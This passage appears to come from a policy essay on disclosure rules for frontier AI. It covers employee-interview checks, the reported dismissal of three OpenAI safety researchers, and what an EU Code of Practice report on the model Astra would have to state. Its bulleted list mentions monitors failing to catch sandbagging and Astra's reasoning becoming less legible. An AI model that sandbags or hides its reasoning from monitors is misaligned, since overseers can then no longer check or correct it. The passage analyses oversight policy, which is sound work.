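Redwood's idea of checking company reports by interviewing employees depends on employees feeling free to talk. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who had raised concerns about keeping models legible. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* reports that Korbak and Balesni said the company had objected to their contacts with outside safety organisations, while Wang said the company had cited her access to an executive's email. OpenAI says that the three researchers mishandled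 sensitive information and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. Whoever is right, a disclosure law that relied on interviews would need to protect the employees interviewed.

In Europe the recipient of such a disclosure already exists. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that Pachocki co-wrote the 2025 position paper asking developers to report monitorability, and that the EU's Code of Practice turns this request into a filing to the AI Office. If OpenAI followed the Code for Astra, its Model Report would have had to include:

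- a general description of the architecture and how it differs from that of OpenAI's other models, which should cover recurrent depth if Astra uses it;
- the monitorability results relevant to loss of control, and how testers obtained them;
- the known limits of its safety measures, such as the monitors' failure to catch sandbagging;
- any loss of legibility, such as AISI's finding that Astra writes in a more compressed style than Sol, with more phrases whose meaning is unclear;
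- its reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable, and the conditions under which they would no longer hold.

The last item would have put pressure on OpenAI to tell the AI Office what its unstated limit is. The report would have been due by the time Astra went on the European market, too late to influence the design. The public might have seen only a summary. Since the Code sets no minimum for monitorability, OpenAI could have reported a substantial decline, explained why it thought the risk acceptable, and released the model.
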